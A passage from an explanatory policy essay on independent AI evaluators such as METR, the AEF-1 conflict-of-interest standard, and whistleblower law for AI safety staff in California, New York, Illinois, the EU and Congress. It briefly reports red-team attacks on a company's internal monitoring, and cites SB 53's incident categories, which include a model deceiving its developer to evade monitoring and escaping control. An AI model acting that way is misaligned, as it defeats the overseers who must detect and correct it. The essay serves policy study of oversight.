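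Gyges also thinks METR is too small, with about 35 employees against Anthropic's thousands. Small teams have still found faults in safeguards. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, did the same at OpenAI with similar results. But a few people cannot watch enough of a company to show that nothing has gone wrong.

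The last objection, which Gyges considers the least important, may be the hardest to answer. No law requires Anthropic to admit METR, so the company can stop inviting evaluators who become inconvenient. METR does not seem to have replied to Gyges directly. Its funding rules, its policy of disclosing conflicts it cannot remove, and its published criticism of Anthropic answer part of the case, but they do not give METR any authority over Anthropic.

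### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has written a standard, AEF-1, for evaluations that claim to be independent. Under the standard, the company being evaluated must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. The evaluator must also publish and follow a conflict of interest policy and clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. Evaluators can complete a checklist to show whether they complied.

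In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard has large gaps. The checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator who left the company last month or hopes to join it next month can truthfully answer no. By comparison, *PNAS*, a leading scientific journal, requires authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

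This happened in METR's November assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's evidence appears to come from METR's disclosures, so METR does not seem to have hidden the talks. But disclosure does not remove the temptation to please a future employer, who may offer a much higher salary and shares. American law makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before they join a bank they supervised, and AEF-1 could include a similar rule.

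Past employment is a harder case. Bak-Coleman points out that Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and then worked on a report evaluating OpenAI, and that his old job was missing from the checklist. Cunningham was critical of OpenAI's economic research when he left, so any bias could just as easily have been against the company. His knowledge of OpenAI was probably useful too. Readers should know about such a job, but banning former employees would exclude many of the people best able to do the work.

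Bak-Coleman also worries about evaluators' ties to competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not forbid the assessment. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists use a stricter rule when they write treatment guidelines, under which a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendation. An evaluator who is in talks about a job could follow a similar rule by helping to gather evidence and leaving the conclusions to colleagues.

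He also objects that AEF-1 does not reveal donors' stakes in AI companies and cannot stop companies from using future access as leverage. The forum could fix the first problem by requiring more disclosure, but it cannot fix the second. Everyone already knows that the company controls access, and an evaluator who wants to be invited back cannot remove that conflict by recusing herself.

### What an outside employer changes

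METR's evaluators do not lose money when a launch is delayed, and Anthropic cannot cancel their shares or pass them over for promotion. They therefore lack most of the personal stake an Anthropic employee has in a successful release. Their own employer should also be pleased when they find something wrong.

But that employer has its own interests, as David Kern's hospital did. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it needs access to do its most important work. An evaluator might be willing to publish a harsh finding while their manager worries about losing access for the next assessment. The pressure then falls on the organisation, and readers would have no easy way to tell that a report had been softened.

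Anthropic also chose its evaluators, much as coal companies chose their X-ray readers. This is less worrying in METR's case, because Anthropic gave METR the best access of any evaluator months after METR had rejected the reasoning in one of Anthropic's reports. A company looking only for approval would have chosen someone else. Still, outsiders cannot know which evaluators a company considered and turned down.

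Evaluators working inside Anthropic owe the company secrecy about much of what they learn, which conflicts with METR's mission to inform the public. If a result that Anthropic can redact convinces an evaluator that a model is dangerous, she can publish her conclusion and tell readers that the best evidence for it is missing, but Anthropic can still release the model. She may also come to like and trust the people she works with every day. Rotating evaluators would help with that, although each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

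A contract that guaranteed access for several years would reduce evaluators' fear of exclusion, because a company could not end the arrangement after one bad report. Giving several evaluators equal access would also help. If METR softened a finding to protect its place at Anthropic, another team that had seen the same evidence could contradict it. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic eventually wants several evaluators to have METR's level of access and each publish its own analysis.

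## Whistleblower laws and professional codes for AI safety staff

METR can publish conclusions that Anthropic dislikes because its agreement with the company allows it to. Safety employees have no such agreement and depend on whistleblower laws, which forbid employers to punish people for reporting certain things to certain recipients. California is the only American state with a law already in force that specifically protects AI safety staff. It covers reports to a manager or a government agency, but not to the press. Computing also has codes of ethics that put the public first, but they do not bind employers.

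### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against a "covered employee" who makes certain reports, meaning an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a catastrophe that a model helps cause, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

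This definition applies specifically to safety staff. A tester who checks whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen would qualify, but Jacob Coxon probably would not have, because he worked on pretraining at Anthropic. METR's evaluators do not qualify because Anthropic does not employ them.

An earlier draft of SB 53 protected employees and contractors more generally, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments that narrowed this protection. Under the final law, an engineer who knew that somebody had deleted a result from a risk report would not be a covered employee if assessing risk was not her job. SB 53 leaves intact California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, but that law would not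 protect her if she reported a danger that broke no law.

The definition depends on a person's responsibilities, not her job title, so a company could not remove a tester's protection simply by moving her to a product team.

A covered employee can report either of two things:

- The company has broken SB 53's own rules, for example by publishing a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.
- The company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk, even if they are legal.

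She needs only reasonable cause to believe this, so an honest and reasonable mistake does not cost her the protection.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The act does not specify how likely the harm has to be. A judge might not consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths "material", even though it amounts to 1,000 deaths on average.

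Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider this threshold too high. It applies only to reports about danger, so an employee who reports a breach of SB 53 does not have to show that anyone might die. But they describe a case that would probably fall outside the act. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. A chatbot that harms children one at a time would not meet the threshold of 50 people in a single incident.

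The act protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except any accused in the report.

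### Retaliation claims

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, a court order and her lawyers' fees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). She must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway for legitimate reasons.

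This burden of proof matters because employers can usually find another reason to dismiss someone. OpenAI gave the public few details about why it fired three safety researchers in October 2026, but in a case under SB 53 it might have to produce detailed evidence. The researchers would first have to show they had made a protected report. Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR probably would not count, because the act does not cover reports to outside evaluators.

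A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would discourage the employee's colleagues from speaking up. But this relief comes after the company has acted, whereas a French employer needs permission before it dismisses a company doctor.

No employee appears to have brought a case under SB 53's whistleblower provisions by early December 2026. The closest case is a lawsuit that Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, filed in California that June. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim says that an xAI co-founder rejected his safety proposals and fired him just before he was due to present on AI safety to company leaders. xAI fired him in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so he is suing for retaliation and wrongful discharge under other California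 law.

Kim argues in his lawsuit that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". He probably had to connect safety to lawbreaking because the general whistleblower law protects reports of illegality. Under SB 53, a safety employee could argue instead that the danger was grave enough to warrant protection.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not protect whistleblowers. Lawmakers removed a section of the original version that would have protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). They also dropped a requirement for outside audits (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

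A safety researcher in New York still has some protection, because the state's general labour law covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law sets no minimum number of victims and applies to all employees, so it protects more people than SB 53 does, although it was not written with AI in mind.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027, and it does protect staff. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it bars developers from using rules or contracts to stop covered employees from disclosing violations of the act, and from retaliating against those who do. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that employees can use the attorney general's hotline. It also presents Illinois's anonymous internal channel, with its monthly updates, as an improvement on California's SB 53,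 which already requires the same thing.

Illinois's act is weaker in one way because, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, only the attorney general can enforce it. An employee who loses her job therefore cannot sue under it. She would need the state's general whistleblower law, which since 2025 has also covered reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

Illinois goes further than the other two states on audits. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it complies with the act's safety framework requirements. The act also sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and on publishing the reports. The federal government may require outside audits sooner. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 a White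 House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

An auditor could help a tester whose result has disappeared if the company's framework commits the company to reporting such results. But an auditor who checks only compliance has no grounds to object to a dangerous release that the framework allows. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so it could look for a lenient one.

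### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers employees, former employees, contractors, shareholders and job applicants, including many of the people SB 53 leaves out. If someone suffers harm at work after making a report, the employer must prove it acted for other reasons.

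The directive also protects some disclosures to the public. A person can go to the press if she has reported to the authorities and they have taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She can go immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe the public is in imminent danger. This is close to what the "Right to Warn" signatories asked for, except that the law rather than the employee sets the conditions.

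In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches. People can report anonymously in any official EU language and exchange messages with the office through an encrypted inbox. A researcher in San Francisco could also use the tool, but she probably could not use European law to fight a dismissal there.

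### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with cosponsors from both parties. It would protect people who report violations of law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. People who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

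That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues note that this version also covers contractors. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the defence bill had passed the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October. No federal protection for AI whistleblowers appears to have become law by early December.

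Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that Grassley's bill, even if it passes, could leave out evaluators hired on contract to test companies' models and employees who report violations of state AI law. A tester who told a federal agency that her company had broken SB 53 might therefore have to rely on California law for protection.

Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Hashim and colleagues. A tester in California could then report to a federal official in her own building, and SB 53 already protects reports to federal authorities.

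### A result missing from a risk report

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco publishes a risk report on a new model and calls the danger from biological weapons low. A safety researcher knows that the model got past a difficult laboratory step in four of twenty runs, and she cannot find this result in the report.

The omission may be illegal, depending on why the company left the result out. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, but not every individual result. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. If executives removed the result because it might delay the launch, the report is probably misleading. If the team repeated the test 100 times without a single success and concluded that the first result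 was an error, the company has a better defence.

The company could also have redacted the result to protect trade secrets or public safety. It would then have to describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely could, and keep the full version for five years, so the researcher should check whether the report mentions one.

She does not have to settle these questions before she reports the omission. If she has reasonable cause to believe the report is misleading, her protection depends on whom she tells.

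| Recipient | Protection from retaliation under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes |
| A safety colleague with authority to investigate or correct the report | Yes |
| A colleague without that authority | No |
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Yes |
| An outside evaluator such as METR | No |
| A journalist or the public | No |

A company's own rules may allow staff to tell outsiders more than SB 53 protects. Anthropic, for instance, encourages its staff to talk to METR's evaluators. But the company can change its rules, and if it does, SB 53 gives staff no right to continue those conversations.

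She would probably start by asking whoever wrote the report, in case there is a simple explanation. If she fears retaliation, she could use the anonymous channel, but if only a few people know about the result, they could guess who she is. A monthly update would also be of little use if the release is a week away.

If she goes to the attorney general, he can sue the company for up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its stock listing, so the bad publicity would probably hurt more than the fine. But the public may never learn about the four runs, because her report is exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general can share it with other parts of government, and each year from 2027 he must publish anonymous, aggregated information about such reports.

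If the omission is dangerous but lawful, because the company honestly and reasonably considered the result unimportant, the researcher can still report the danger. She could argue that the model might help someone make a weapon capable of killing more than 50 people. The company could reply that one laboratory step is not a weapon, or that the same instructions are available elsewhere, since SB 53 excludes risks from information publicly accessible in substantially similar form. She would probably be protected, because her belief has to be reasonable rather than correct, but no court has decided such a case.

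The larger problem is that SB 53 doesn't let the attorney general penalise a lawful omission or stop the release, so the researcher may keep her job while the company releases the model as planned.

She would have other options in some places. In New York, she could report the danger to a supervisor or public body without showing that it might injure 50 people. In Dublin, the EU directive would cover an omission that defeats the purpose of the AI Act, even if the omission is not strictly unlawful. If the company is listed on an American stock exchange, she could argue that the report misled investors. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress.

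She should see a lawyer before she takes any documents. Federal trade secrets law lets her show confidential material to a lawyer or a government official in order to report a suspected violation of law. If she believes the omission is lawful, that exemption may not cover her.

### The ACM and IEEE codes

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society of computing professionals, adopted its current code of ethics in 2018. Under the code, "the public good is the paramount consideration". Members of IEEE, the engineering association, promise to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public.

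The ACM's code applies fairly well to the case of the missing result. It requires members to evaluate systems thoroughly, including their possible risks, and to report signs of danger. If leaders do nothing, members may need to blow the whistle, but they should first assess the situation carefully. They can break confidentiality to tell the appropriate authorities about violations of the law, of an organisation's rules or of the code itself. Unlike SB 53, the code has no threshold of 50 victims.

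No researcher can lose a licence for breaching the ACM or IEEE code, because training or testing an AI model does not require one. The two associations can discipline only their members, and the most they can do is expel them, which does not stop them from working in AI. The codes also do not bind employers, so a company that fires a researcher for following one has broken no rule of either association.

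Reading a code may not change people's decisions much either. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They gave 168 software engineering students and professional developers 11 short scenarios and told some participants to consider the ACM's code, which made no observable difference to their answers. The participants faced no real pressure from an employer, so the study cannot show whether a code helps someone who already wants to object, as medicine's rules helped the navy nurse at Guantánamo.

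### Proposals for an oath or a licence

In 2018 Brad Smith and Harry Shum of Microsoft suggested that programmers might one day take an oath like the one doctors take. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded by drafting one for people who work on AI, based on a modern version of the Hippocratic oath.

There is some evidence that oaths work, even though dishonest people will swear to anything. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths on more than 21,000 people in an online game where players could earn more by cheating on their taxes. Ten of the oaths improved compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. But the players took the oath just before playing for small sums, while a safety researcher might have taken hers years earlier and own millions of dollars in shares. She also may not think it dishonest to leave out a doubtful result.

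In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes a more ambitious system in which engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, and their profession would write technical standards and discipline its members. Sharma argues that engineers now build what profit-seeking companies tell them to build, and that belonging to a profession would give them grounds to refuse. One of the bills that Hashim and colleagues describe, the MONITOR Act, would instead require a licence for each advanced model but not for the people who make it.

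Licensing could make a tester's refusal to sign a report more effective, because the company could not use an unlicensed tester instead. It could still look for another licensed tester willing to sign, so licensing would help most if testers expected to lose their licences for signing a misleading report.

Critics of licensing can point out that AI has no settled body of knowledge to test people on. The ACM made a similar argument in 1999 when it opposed licences for software engineers, which Texas had just introduced. A national exam for software engineers followed in 2013, but only 81 people took it before the organisers discontinued it in 2019. Most American states exempt many engineers who work in-house for a company, so few programmers had reason to take it.

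In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), the Oxford AI ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argues that doctors share a common aim, the patient's health, while AI developers have no equivalent and mostly serve their employers. Medicine also has a long professional history, proven ways of putting principles into practice, and legal accountability. Mittelstadt nonetheless finds it odd that societies license doctors and lawyers but not the people who build systems to replace their judgement, and suggests treating AI development as a profession with similar obligations.

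AI safety lacks settled methods, which is a good reason not to test people on how to align a superintelligence but a weaker reason to reject rules about honest reporting.

Requiring a licence could also do harm. It might keep out capable researchers who lack formal qualifications, or encourage companies to move work to countries that do not require a licence. Company insiders would probably write many of the standards, as military officials did with the psychologists' code. Employers could file complaints against testers who speak up, as some French employers have done against company doctors.

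Regulators could avoid some of these problems by licensing only the people who sign risk reports at the largest developers. This would affect perhaps a few dozen people and exempt students, academics and small companies. Each signatory would certify that the report included every result that might change a reader's view of the risk, and could lose the right to sign for knowingly leaving one out. A researcher whose result was omitted could then take it to a disciplinary panel, but would need legal protection for doing so, because SB 53 covers reports to government authorities and not to a professional body.
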